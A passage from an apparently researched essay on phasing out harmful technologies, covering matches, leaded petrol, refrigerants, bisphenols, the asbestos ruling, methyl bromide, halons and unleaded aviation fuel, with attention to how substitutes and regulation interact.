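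The news from 2026 is more encouraging but harder to interpret, because some of the conditions that reduced emissions may not last. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, found that China's emissions fell by 1 per cent in the second quarter, when a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies. Global Times' *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported a larger fall of 3.1 per cent in the third quarter. Chinese grids were wasting less wind and solar power by then, but mild weather had also reduced demand.

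Governments have found it easier to agree on promoting the substitute than on restricting the old technology. AP reports that they failed to agree on reducing fossil fuel use at the 2026 UN climate summit in Turkey. About 80 countries backed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of energy use from roughly 21 per cent to 35 per cent by 2035. A country could keep this pledge without burning less fuel if fossil plants supplied the extra electricity.

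### White phosphorus matches

Nineteenth-century matches with white phosphorus in their heads lit on any rough surface. Workers who made them breathed the vapour, and some developed "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone died and rotted. By the 1850s, Swedish manufacturers were selling a safer match that used red phosphorus, a much less poisonous form, on the side of the box instead of in the match head. But the new match lit only on its own box, and the old kind was cheap.

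In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a match factory in London that used red phosphorus, paid its workers better than other match makers did and charged more for its matches. The factory closed about ten years later. This was not a clean test of the substitute, since the higher wages also raised the price. Still, people who used matches at home were in little danger of phossy jaw, so their only reason to pay extra was sympathy for the workers.

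A closer substitute arrived in 1898, when two French chemists, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulphide (P₄S₃). It would strike anywhere, and making it did not cause the disease. The French state switched almost immediately. It had a monopoly on matches, so no domestic competitor could undercut it by continuing to use white phosphorus. Bryant & May, the largest British manufacturer, gave up white phosphorus in 1901, seven years before Parliament banned it. A good drop-in substitute thus persuaded some private companies to change, but others kept using white phosphorus.

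Seven countries initially signed the Bern Convention of 1906, agreeing to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Britain did not sign at first, but it passed its own ban in 1908 and joined. Finland and Denmark had already banned the matches in the 1870s, when the only substitute was a match that had to be struck on the box. Their governments evidently thought that a slightly less convenient match was good enough, much as the American government later decided that people could manage with pump sprays.

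The United States did not join the convention. Its federal government was widely thought to have no constitutional power to forbid manufacturing within a state, but it could tax the product. However, the Diamond Match Company, by far the largest American producer, owned the American patent on the sesquisulphide match, so a tax that drove out white phosphorus would have left its rivals dependent on Diamond's patent. Diamond gave up the patent in January 1911, after President William Howard Taft urged it to. In April 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents per hundred white phosphorus matches, which was too high for any manufacturer to pay and stay in business. The tax was to take effect in July 1913, and Congress also banned the import and export of the matches.

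By then the substitute was cheap, effective and free for anyone to copy. The tax was still needed because factory owners saved money by using the old technology, while their workers bore the harm. An owner who switched also risked being undercut by competitors who did not. The tax removed those competitors' advantage, and because the patent had been released, Congress could impose the tax without handing the industry to one company.

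### Leaded petrol

Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites too early in the cylinder. Thomas Midgley had found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. The lead came out in the exhaust and damaged the brains of children who breathed it or swallowed it in dust.

Refiners had other ways to prevent knocking. A fuel's resistance to knocking, measured by its octane number, depends largely on the shape of its molecules. Refiners could turn straight chains of carbon atoms into branched ones, a process called isomerisation, or into rings. They could also blend in alcohol. All of these methods cost more than adding a few grams of lead, so most refiners had little reason to use them.

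This changed because of efforts to deal with a different problem, smog. In the 1970s car makers began fitting catalytic converters, which remove smog-forming gases from the exhaust. Lead coats the catalyst and ruins it, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. Drivers would not buy these cars until filling stations sold unleaded petrol, and filling stations had no reason to install another pump for cars that were not yet on the road. Zeppini and colleagues describe the same difficulty between car makers and fuel companies over hydrogen. The American government solved the petrol problem by requiring the larger stations to stock unleaded in time for the first converters.

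These rules covered new cars. In his chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*, Peter Newman, an Australian academic who campaigned against leaded petrol, writes that politicians mostly waited for new cars to replace old ones, and that drivers of older cars went on buying leaded fuel unless governments stepped in. Australia required stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1985 and new cars to have converters from 1986, but it did not finish removing lead until January 2002. In the United States, leaded petrol was usually cheaper at the pump, so some drivers put it in cars with converters, and the lead destroyed the converters.

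The United States responded by limiting the lead itself. From 1982, refiners could use an average of up to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency cut this limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. For most of this period, refiners could trade the right to use lead. Suppose two refineries each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol under the 1.1-gram limit. If one used only 0.9 grams per gallon, it could sell the rights to its unused 20 million grams to the other, which could then use 1.3 grams per gallon while the average across both stayed at 1.1.

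The economists Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell studied the effect on refineries in a 2003 article, using data on when American refineries installed isomerisation equipment between 1971 and 1995. Refineries were more likely to install it when the limits were tighter. Those that could install it cheaply were much more likely to do so, relative to those with high costs, under the trading system than when each refinery had to meet the limit by itself. We would expect this if the refineries with low costs were installing it partly to sell their spare lead rights. The limit caused the reduction, though trading could lower its cost. The United States banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

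Leaded petrol lasted much longer elsewhere. Japan became the first country to remove it completely in 1986, and Algeria became the last to stop selling it for road use in July 2021. The substitute was in mass production for most of those 35 years. The World Bank said in the 1990s that the change was cheap and technically possible for all cars. Newman puts much of the blame on Octel, which made the lead additive. Octel told governments and motorists that unleaded petrol was suitable only for cars with converters and could damage older engines. The worry about engines was partly justified, because manufacturers had designed valve seats that relied on lead deposits, but better valves and pistons solved the problem. Newman also mentions bribery in some poorer countries. Drivers there often could not choose unleaded petrol, because many pumps were not labelled to show whether the fuel contained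 lead, and some people bought it by the litre from unmarked cans at the roadside.

Exhaust limits led to new cars with catalytic converters, which could not use leaded fuel, and another rule required filling stations to sell unleaded. For cars already on the road, only a limit or ban on lead could bring the change before the cars were scrapped. Electricity has no equivalent of the catalytic converter, so a coal plant can supply the same grid as a solar farm for as long as its owner covers the running costs. Closing it early takes a carbon price high enough to make it unprofitable, a closure date set by law, or so much cheap solar power and storage that it can no longer sell its output.

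## Substitutes that bring new hazards

How much good a ban does depends on what people use instead. When the replacement proves about as harmful as the original, or worse, specialists call it a regrettable substitution. Refrigerants show how hard this is to avoid. Manufacturers have changed the main type four times since 1930, each time to reduce a known hazard, and each replacement had a hazard of its own.

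### Four changes of refrigerant

Scientists compare these gases by two measures. Ozone-depletion potential is the amount of ozone a kilogram of the gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential is the heat a kilogram traps over a hundred years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

| Class | Example | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential | Main hazard |
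|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gases | Ammonia | 0 | about 0 | Poisonous, can burn |
| CFCs | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Ozone loss, strong warming |
| HCFCs | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Some ozone loss, warming |
| HFCs | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Warming |
| Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) | HFO-1234yf | 0 | less than 1 | Burns weakly, forms a persistent acid |

The figures for CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a are the ones the Montreal Protocol uses. Later estimates differ slightly.

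CFCs removed an obvious hazard. In the late 1920s, methyl chloride leaking from refrigerators killed several people in Chicago. Midgley introduced CFC-12 to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. Nobody could have tested it for damage to ozone, because scientists were only beginning to explain how the ozone layer forms, and they did not detect CFCs in the open air until about 1971.

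Governments accepted HCFCs as a stopgap, knowing that these chemicals would do some damage to ozone. In 2007 they brought the phase-out dates forward to 2020 for industrialised countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old machines.

HFCs removed the remaining danger to ozone but still warmed the climate, and this was known before industry adopted them. The producers' own environmental programme was studying the warming effect by 1990. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific panel, published a warming potential of 1,200 for HFC-134a. DuPont introduced its first branded HFC refrigerants in 1991. Columbia Climate School's *Climate Change and the Complexity of Science* is therefore wrong to argue that even a precautionary policy might not have prevented the warming because nobody knew about it at the time. The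 same argument would be a fair defence of adopting CFCs in 1930.

Whether HFC-134a was a regrettable substitute depends on what it is compared with. A kilogram of it traps about an eighth as much heat as a kilogram of CFC-12, so replacing CFC-12 with it helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But in household refrigerators the alternative was a few tens of grams of propane or isobutane, which trap almost no heat. And as more people bought air conditioners, total emissions of HFCs grew quickly.

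HFOs, the less stable molecules with a double bond, break up in the air within days or weeks. HFO-1234yf reached new cars in the early 2010s, after a 2006 European Union law set a limit on warming potential that HFC-134a could not meet. It is mildly flammable, and the German car maker Daimler objected to it in 2012 after it caught fire in the company's crash simulations. Nearly all HFO-1234yf turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in the air, compared with roughly a tenth or a fifth of HFC-134a. Rain washes TFA into rivers and groundwater, where hardly anything breaks it down.

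Chemists knew this before car makers adopted the gas, because they had worked out in the 1990s how HFC-134a forms TFA. They still disagree about how much it matters. Scientists advising the Montreal Protocol have judged that the amounts expected from refrigerants pose very little risk this century, but in 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. Some HFOs form much less TFA than HFO-1234yf does, and pesticides also produce it.

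### The Kigali Amendment

Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed in 2009 that the Montreal Protocol control HFCs, even though these gases do not harm ozone. Officials of the UN climate treaty objected that HFCs were their responsibility. The protocol's parties agreed to the change in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it came into force in 2019.

The amendment phases down HFCs without eliminating them. Each country's limit is a share of a baseline, which is its HFC use in certain years plus an allowance for HCFCs.

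| | Most industrialised countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| First limit | 90% in 2019 | 100% in 2024 | 100% in 2028 |
| Later limits | 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 | 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 90% in 2032, 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042 |
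| Final limit | 15% in 2036 | 20% in 2045 | 15% in 2047 |

The limits weight each gas by its warming potential, so a country can meet the early limits without giving up HFCs. R-410A, the mixture that came to dominate small air conditioners, has a warming potential of about 2,090, while HFC-32, one of its two ingredients, has a warming potential of 675. An air-conditioner factory that switches from the mixture to pure HFC-32 cuts its weighted total by two-thirds, but HFC-32 is mildly flammable.

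According to Columbia Climate School's article, diplomacy becomes possible once the replacement technology is available, and American chemical companies were already patenting climate-friendlier refrigerants during the negotiations. The substitutes were further along than in 1987. But the European law on car air conditioners had already given companies a reason to develop one of them, so here too a rule came before the substitute, though in a smaller market.

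By January 2026, 172 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The US Senate approved it in September 2022 with votes from more than 20 Republicans, after American chemical and air-conditioning companies supported it. From 2033, countries that have ratified the amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not.

Climate scientists estimated in 2013 that controlling HFCs could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100, assuming that HFC use would otherwise have kept growing fast.

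### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Shop receipts are usually printed on thermal paper, which has a colourless dye in its coating. Where the printer heats the paper, the dye reacts with a weak acid called a developer and turns dark. For years the usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which is also used in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen in the body, and some of it rubs off on people's hands when they touch receipts.

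A BPA molecule has two phenol groups, each a ring of six carbon atoms with an oxygen and a hydrogen attached. The phenols supply the weak acid that darkens the dye. They also help BPA fit the body's oestrogen receptors, because natural oestrogen has a phenol at one end. Bisphenol S (BPS) has the same two phenols with a different link between them. It can replace BPA with little change to the paper, and a company using it can truthfully advertise its paper as BPA-free. Appleton Papers, a large American manufacturer, switched from BPA to BPS in 2006, although laboratory studies had already found oestrogen-like activity in BPS.

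In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed tests that compared BPS with BPA. On average, BPS had about a third of BPA's potency on oestrogen receptors, though results varied widely between tests. A less potent chemical can still do as much harm if far more of it reaches the bloodstream. Véronique Gayrard and colleagues reported in 2019 that when piglets swallowed the chemicals, more than half of the BPS reached the bloodstream unchanged, compared with less than 1 per cent of the BPA.

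The European Union restricted BPA in thermal paper from January 2020, and many paper makers switched to BPS. Three years later, the EU's chemicals agency added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern because of its effects on hormones and reproduction. The restriction covered only BPA, so companies could comply by using a closely related chemical. The EU's later ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols that it has classified as hazardous.

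### Comparing alternatives before choosing one

Alternatives assessment is a procedure for finding such problems before companies switch. Assessors first define the function that a substitute must serve. For receipts, it could be "a developer for thermal paper", "a printed slip" or "a record of the sale". These definitions roughly match the three levels that Tickner and colleagues distinguish. The assessors then list the options, which for "a record of the sale" include an emailed receipt or no receipt at all.

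For each chemical on the list, assessors collect evidence on a standard set of harms, such as cancer, birth defects, effects on hormones and poisoning of fish, and on how long the chemical lasts in the environment. They should record a missing study as a gap in the evidence, because scoring it as a low hazard would favor the least-tested chemicals. They also estimate exposure, since a cashier handles hundreds of receipts a day and a customer only a few. Finally, they consider cost and performance, since the print must not fade in a drawer or turn black in a hot van.

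Usually no option is best on every criterion. Assessors can rule out the most hazardous chemicals before they look at price, or give each criterion a weight and add up the scores. The first approach prevents a low price from making up for a serious hazard. The second is more flexible, but the ranking can depend on weights that nobody agrees on. After people switch to a substitute, somebody has to keep measuring their exposure to it. By 2012 researchers had found BPS, a substitute for BPA, in most of the urine samples they tested from the United States and seven Asian countries.

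The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an assessment of this kind for thermal paper in 2014. It compared BPA with 19 other chemical developers, including BPS, and found none that was clearly safer. This was still useful to know, because it suggested that swapping one developer for another would not solve the problem.

An assessment should also cover how the substitute is made. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, says in Chemical Processing's *ACC Responds to Methylene Chloride Ban* (2024) that manufacturers of low-warming refrigerants use methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, as an ingredient. Using it in a closed chemical plant exposes fewer people than stripping paint with it, but the plant's workers still need protection.

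The procedure would have identified the warming effect of HFC-134a, but it would have approved CFC-12 in 1930 because nobody was checking for ozone damage. CFC-12's persistence might have given some warning. A chemical that lasts for decades can build up before anyone discovers the harm it does, and the harm continues after production stops. Assessors can measure how long a chemical lasts without knowing what harm to look for, so TFA's persistence is a good reason to be wary of it while its toxicity is in dispute.

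### The asbestos ruling of 1991

A substitute's hazards can also become an argument for keeping the old technology. Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral whose dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases when inhaled. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned nearly all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The ban had three stages, running to 1996 and timed partly by how soon substitutes would be ready. EPA estimated that over 13 years the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if later deaths were given less weight, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

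The asbestos industry argued that the substitutes were worse products and carried their own risks. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Smith (1991), writing for the three judges, gave two main grounds. First, the law then required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately control the risk, and the agency had not worked out what milder measures would achieve. Second, EPA had refused to weigh the hazards of the substitutes, some of which contained known carcinogens. EPA had reasoned that action on a well-understood danger should not wait until someone had measured the risks of every replacement. Smith rejected this because a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

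Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban was supposed to prevent. Manufacturers were already designing new cars for other brake linings, but millions of older cars had brakes designed around asbestos. In a report commissioned by EPA, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers doubted that safe replacement linings would be ready soon. If the new linings stopped these cars less well, the ban could have killed more people on the roads than it saved from cancer. EPA replied that another agency would soon regulate the linings, but regulation would not help if nobody yet knew how to make good ones.

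The case for a ban was weaker for water pipes. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos-cement pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The likely replacements were iron pipe and PVC, a plastic made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe.

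Smith overstated this point in one place. He compared an estimate of up to twenty deaths a year from PVC plants with the fraction of a life a year that the pipe ban might save. But the estimate covered the plants' whole output, when only the extra PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe was relevant. By the same estimate, strict controls could reduce the deaths from twenty a year to one.

The ruling also addressed whether regulators can ban a product before a substitute exists. EPA had argued that the ban itself would lead companies to invent cheap replacements, and that it could grant waivers if they failed. The court agreed that a ban can produce "great innovation", but held that EPA needed a stronger case to ban a product with no substitute. It also held that waivers did not reduce this burden, because each company would have to persuade the agency that it deserved one.

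The judges required EPA to compare asbestos with a likely substitute only once somebody produced credible evidence that the substitute was dangerous. EPA did not have to seek out and test every possible replacement. The judges also left part of the ban in place, so EPA could still forbid new uses of asbestos and products that were no longer being made when it issued the rule.

### American asbestos law since the ruling

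EPA could have tried again with a narrower rule for new cars, where the court had said the ban appeared reasonable, but it did not. According to Rothschild (2024), people long regarded the Toxic Substances Control Act as having no practical effect after the ruling, even though companies had never tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes a year at its peak in 1973 to less than 1,000 by the late 2010s. Lawsuits by sick workers probably contributed more to the decline than any federal rule. But the ruling left many uses legal for decades, and it seems to have discouraged EPA from banning other chemicals that attracted fewer lawsuits.

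Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that EPA now considers cost when choosing how to address a chemical's unreasonable risk, but not when deciding whether that risk exists. Before banning a use, EPA must also consider whether feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be available in time, so the substitute's hazards are still part of the decision.

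In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Deadlines vary by use, and some chlorine plants have up to twelve years. These plants use asbestos diaphragms to separate chlorine from the other products. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) reports that the chlorine producer Olin told EPA in 2022 that there were no acceptable replacements. Other plants already made chlorine with plastic membranes, so Olin's claim is more plausible if it meant that none would fit its existing equipment. But the membranes are made of fluorinated plastics, which belong to the same large family of persistent chemicals as TFA.

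EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but a year later it was defending the rule in court (E&E News, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges because neither the companies nor the unions and health groups had shown that the rule harmed them in a way that entitled them to sue (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026). The ban therefore stands, but the court has not ruled on whether it is lawful. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

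On 15 September 2026, the same court made future bans less certain by striking down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, which had prohibited most uses of the solvent. It found, among other faults, that the agency had not properly considered alternatives to a ban or the availability of substitutes. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* notes that the judges stopped short of restoring the "least burdensome" test. But according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the decision could disrupt EPA's work as much as the 1991 ruling did, unless a higher court or other appeals courts reject it.

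### How much proof to ask for

Critics of the 1991 ruling object that demanding proof of a substitute's safety protects the known hazard. The substitute has usually been studied for less time, so its harms are less certain. If that uncertainty counts against a change, the old technology stays in use because it is familiar. The demand is also one-sided, since most old chemicals went on sale without passing such a test. And the companies that make the old product have the money and the motive to look for faults in substitutes.

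Suppose a product kills 100 people a year. A substitute has an 80 per cent chance of killing 20 a year and a 20 per cent chance of killing 150, and it will take five years of tests to find out which. On average the substitute would kill 46 people a year (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 150). If the government waits for the tests, 500 people will die in the meantime. If it switches at once and runs the same tests, an average of 230 will die, and it will learn just as much. The government should switch without waiting for proof, even though there is a one in five chance that the substitute is worse.

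If early evidence suggests that the odds are reversed, the substitute would kill 124 people a year on average, and switching before the tests would be a mistake. So the court was right that EPA could not ignore credible evidence about substitutes, and for pipes such evidence might have changed the decision. EPA was also correct that it did not need to measure every risk first. It could have answered the court's objection with rough product-by-product estimates for the two or three most likely replacements, which would have taken far less time than the ten years it had already spent.

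The calculation also assumes that people can switch back. The case for testing first is much stronger for a persistent chemical than for a brake lining, which car makers can recall and replace at some expense. Nobody can recall a gas that stays in the air for a century or an acid that has reached the groundwater, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on new factories will not want to abandon them.

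## Uses where an adequate substitute was late or missing

A substitute can work for most users but not all. Some farmers needed methyl bromide to sterilise soil, aircraft makers needed halons to put out fires, and some pilots needed leaded fuel. In each case the available substitutes lacked one important property. Governments gave these users extra time, and the terms of these extensions affected how hard anyone looked for a replacement.

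### Methyl bromide

Growing strawberries or tomatoes in the same field every year lets root-eating worms, fungi and weeds build up in the soil. Many growers injected methyl bromide under plastic sheets before planting. It boils at about 4 °C, so it spreads through the soil as a gas, and it reacts with proteins found in nearly all living things. One treatment killed the worms, fungi, insects and most weed seeds, and growers could plant within a few weeks. Millers also used it to kill insects, and exporters used it to treat timber and fruit.

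Much of the methyl bromide escaped into the air, where its bromine destroys ozone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most uses by 2005 in industrialised countries and 2015 in developing ones. American law had set an earlier deadline of January 2001, but the Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that Congress moved it to 2005.

Each alternative killed only some of the pests. 1,3-dichloropropene works well on worms but poorly on many fungi. Chloropicrin works well on fungi. Metam sodium kills many weeds but spreads unevenly through soil. Growers could combine them, but they had to find the right mixture for each soil and crop. California also limited the use of 1,3-dichloropropene in each district because the chemical may cause cancer.

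Methyl iodide was the closest thing to a drop-in substitute for methyl bromide. It kills much the same range of pests, and sunlight breaks it down within days, so little of it reaches the ozone layer. But it reacts with DNA, and California lists it as a cause of cancer. In 2007 more than 50 scientists, including several Nobel laureates, urged EPA not to approve it, but the agency approved it that year. California followed in 2010, allowing higher exposures than its own scientific reviewers thought safe. Opponents protested and sued, and few growers used the chemical. In March 2012 the manufacturer, Arysta LifeScience, withdrew it from the American market, saying it was not economically viable.

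So some growers reached the 2005 deadline without an adequate replacement. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains that the treaty lets countries request exemptions for critical uses and use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency. Under criteria from 1997, a country requesting a critical-use exemption must show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no alternative is both technically and economically feasible. It must also show that existing stocks cannot meet the need and that it has a research programme on alternatives.

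The first exemptions were large. According to Down To Earth (2004), the parties allowed industrialised countries more than 15,100 tonnes for 2005. For 2006 they agreed to over 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 provisionally. More than half of the 2005 total went to the United States, whose exemption of about 9,550 tonnes was 37 per cent of its 1991 use. The US exemption fell to about 3,230 tonnes for 2010 and 235 for 2016, when only California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured ham still qualified. The country has had none since. A compliance paper from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat mentions only one country with a critical-use exemption for 2025.

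No new chemical did everything that methyl bromide had done. Growers learned to mix chloropicrin with 1,3-dichloropropene, and less permeable plastic sheets kept the gases in the soil longer, so smaller doses worked. Some growers grafted tomatoes onto resistant rootstocks or stopped using soil. Mills switched to heat or to sulfuryl fluoride, which is a strong greenhouse gas. It is hard to tell how much of the decline in methyl bromide use came from better alternatives and how much from the parties approving less of it each year, because each made the other easier.

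### Halons in aircraft

A fire in an airliner's cargo hold has to stay under control until the crew can land, which may take three hours over an ocean. Halon 1301 does this with very little gas. Flames spread through highly reactive fragments of molecules, including single hydrogen atoms. Halon releases bromine, which forms hydrogen bromide (HBr) and removes them:

H + HBr → H₂ + Br

The bromine then takes a hydrogen atom from the fuel, becomes HBr again and repeats the process. About 5 per cent of halon in the air puts out most fires, and people can breathe that for a few minutes. With carbon dioxide, it takes about 34 per cent, which would kill them. Protecting the same space also takes about twice the mass of carbon dioxide, even though halon gas is about 3.4 times as heavy per litre (34 ÷ 5 ÷ 3.4), and the cylinders are heavier too. But bromine also catalyses the destruction of ozone,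 and halon 1301 does about ten times as much damage per kilogram as CFC-11.

On the ground, many users could accept a heavier system, so they switched to inert gases, HFCs, water mist or ordinary sprinklers. Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy, says that developed countries stopped making halon 1301 in 1994 and that world production ended in 2010. Aircraft engines and cargo holds still depend on it, as do some nuclear power plants, older oil and gas sites and military equipment.

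A replacement for halon 1301 in cargo holds has to pass fire tests designed to show that it is as safe as halon. The testers burn a pan of jet fuel and cardboard boxes of shredded paper, both loose and inside a shipping container. They also simulate an aerosol can bursting in the heat and releasing propane and alcohol. In this last test, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unexpectedly found that some candidates made the explosion more violent when there was too little of the agent to prevent it. The concentration could fall that low in flight, because the gas slowly leaks out of the hold.

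A halon replacement has to do more than pass the fire tests. A 2022 industry assessment for ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also covered whether candidates were less toxic than halon, whether regulators had listed them as hazardous and whether companies could produce them. Aviation Week reported in about 2021 that Verdagent, an agent from the equipment maker Meggitt, had passed the FAA's cargo standard and would need few changes to the aircraft. But the manufacturer still had to build and test a complete system. Another industry paper for ICAO found that more than twenty years of research had yielded only two possible halon replacements for cargo holds in existing aircraft: an inert gas such as nitrogen, and a blend of carbon dioxide and 2-BTP, a bromine compound that breaks down quickly in the air.

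Aircraft makers have begun sharing their test plans and results, much as the CFC producers did with toxicity tests. *CCHRAG Status* (Freiling and de Brito Teixeira, 2024) describes an agreement to protect the companies' confidential information while they do so.

Handheld extinguishers, which mostly contained halon 1211, were easier to replace. Manufacturers now sell ones filled with 2-BTP (sold as Halotron BrX), though AIN's *H3R Aviation Solves Halon Replacement Problem* (2025) puts the cost at four to five times that of halon. For private aircraft, European regulators have also approved portable aerosol extinguishers that cost less than €100, according to aerokurier's *EASA genehmigt Aerosol-Löschmittel*.

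The remaining users rely on halon from old equipment. When a computer centre scraps its fire system or an airline retires an aircraft, technicians recover the gas, and recyclers clean and resell it. H3R Aviation, which sells extinguishers, cites a United Nations estimate of about 20,000 tonnes of halon 1211 in 2022, falling to around 11,000 by 2035. It adds that Europe's removal of handheld halon extinguishers has increased the supply for countries where they remain legal. The European rule therefore stopped local use, but some of the gas will escape elsewhere. Recyclers can also clean and resell halon 1301, though nobody knows exactly how much they will recover or when aviation will run short.

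### Leaded aviation gasoline

Most small aircraft with piston engines burn a leaded fuel called 100LL. The number refers to its octane rating, which measures how well a fuel resists knocking. Pure iso-octane scores 100, and pure heptane, which knocks easily, scores 0. A fuel rated 94 knocks under the same conditions as a mixture of 94 per cent iso-octane and 6 per cent heptane.

High octane matters because engines get more work from fuel when they compress the air more before burning it. If an engine squeezes air to 1/r of its original volume, an ideal calculation gives an efficiency of

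1 − 1/r⁰·⁴

Raising the compression ratio from 7 to 8.5 increases efficiency from 54 to 57.5 per cent, or about 6 per cent more work from the same fuel. But it also means that air entering at 27 °C reaches about 430 °C before the spark, instead of 380 °C, which makes the fuel more likely to knock. Knock can break a piston within minutes. This is especially dangerous in aircraft, because their engines run at high power for long periods and a pilot cannot stop if the engine fails.

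The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) estimates that about 175,000 aircraft with these engines are flying, and that they burned 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023. Many have low-compression engines that can use an existing unleaded fuel, UL94. But a common industry estimate is that roughly 30 per cent of the aircraft need higher octane, and that these burn about 70 per cent of the fuel.

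Researchers have looked for a replacement for 100LL, a leaded aviation gasoline, since at least the early 1990s, and one industry programme evaluated 279 experimental fuels. The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement is not feasible, partly because the specification for 100LL includes lead, so no unleaded fuel can meet it. A few grams of lead per gallon prevent knocking without otherwise changing the fuel much. To replace the lead, fuel makers have to add much larger amounts of other ingredients, which can affect an aircraft's seals, paint and fuel tanks.

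Three unleaded fuels are now competing to replace 100LL. The table draws on the FAA's plan and, for 100R, on AVweb's *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*.

| Fuel | Developer | Approved aircraft | Industry standard | Where it was on sale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | GAMI | Nearly all piston aeroplanes, but not yet helicopters | None | Four American airports |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | More than 1,600 models, about 70% of types | Yes, since 2025 | Some American flight schools, eight European airports |
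| UL100 | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | None yet, decision expected in spring 2027 | For testing only, full standard planned | Not yet on sale |

100R is further from replacing 100LL than the 70 per cent figure suggests. According to the FAA, 100R's American approvals cover the same aircraft that could already use UL94. Swift expects approvals for high-compression engines in 2027.

G100UL has had the broadest approval since 2022, but that has not been enough to get fuel sellers to stock it. The approval route GAMI used required it to show that engines and aircraft using the fuel would still meet the safety rules. The FAA did not examine whether the fuel suited storage tanks, pumps and delivery trucks. GAMI also wrote its own specification instead of seeking one from ASTM International, a standards body whose members review one another's data. The National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded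 Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that fuel sellers at Centennial Airport in Colorado were not interested in G100UL because it had no ASTM standard.

Whether the unleaded fuels damage aircraft is also disputed. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that G100UL was degrading the sealant in fuel tanks. Later that year a California mechanic reported that it damaged paint in some conditions and made rubber seals swell beyond their limits. GAMI recommends seals made of other materials. The FAA says the cause of the sealant damage is hard to establish because surface preparation may matter as well as the fuel. In 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that valve seats were wearing away in its engines running on UL94, and the engine maker Lycoming found that the fuel might contribute in certain conditions.

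The fuels may also be incompatible with one another. Each developer supports mixing its fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with a rival's fuel. Many small airports have only one tank for aviation gasoline, so a pilot could land with half a tank of one fuel at an airport that sells only another. The FAA is testing mixtures of the fuels.

In 2024 Congress directed the FAA to help end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft. The target still stood in late 2026, but the FAA's deputy administrator has called the schedule aggressive (Ryan 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). The agency expects to finish approving and comparing the unleaded replacements in spring 2027, then give the market until mid-to-late 2028 to gain experience with them. According to AVweb's *Final Unleaded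 Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, there are no firm dates for starting the national changeover.

Every aircraft will need at least a new fuel label, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some will need new engine parts. If owners waited until the second half of 2028 to see which fuel their airports chose, they would have 24 to 30 months to convert 175,000 aircraft, or about 6,000 to 7,000 a month. Fuel producers may need more than two years to start making a new fuel in quantity. They also have to stop making the old fuel early enough for the 9 to 18 months' supply usually in the system to run out.

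### How the exemptions worked

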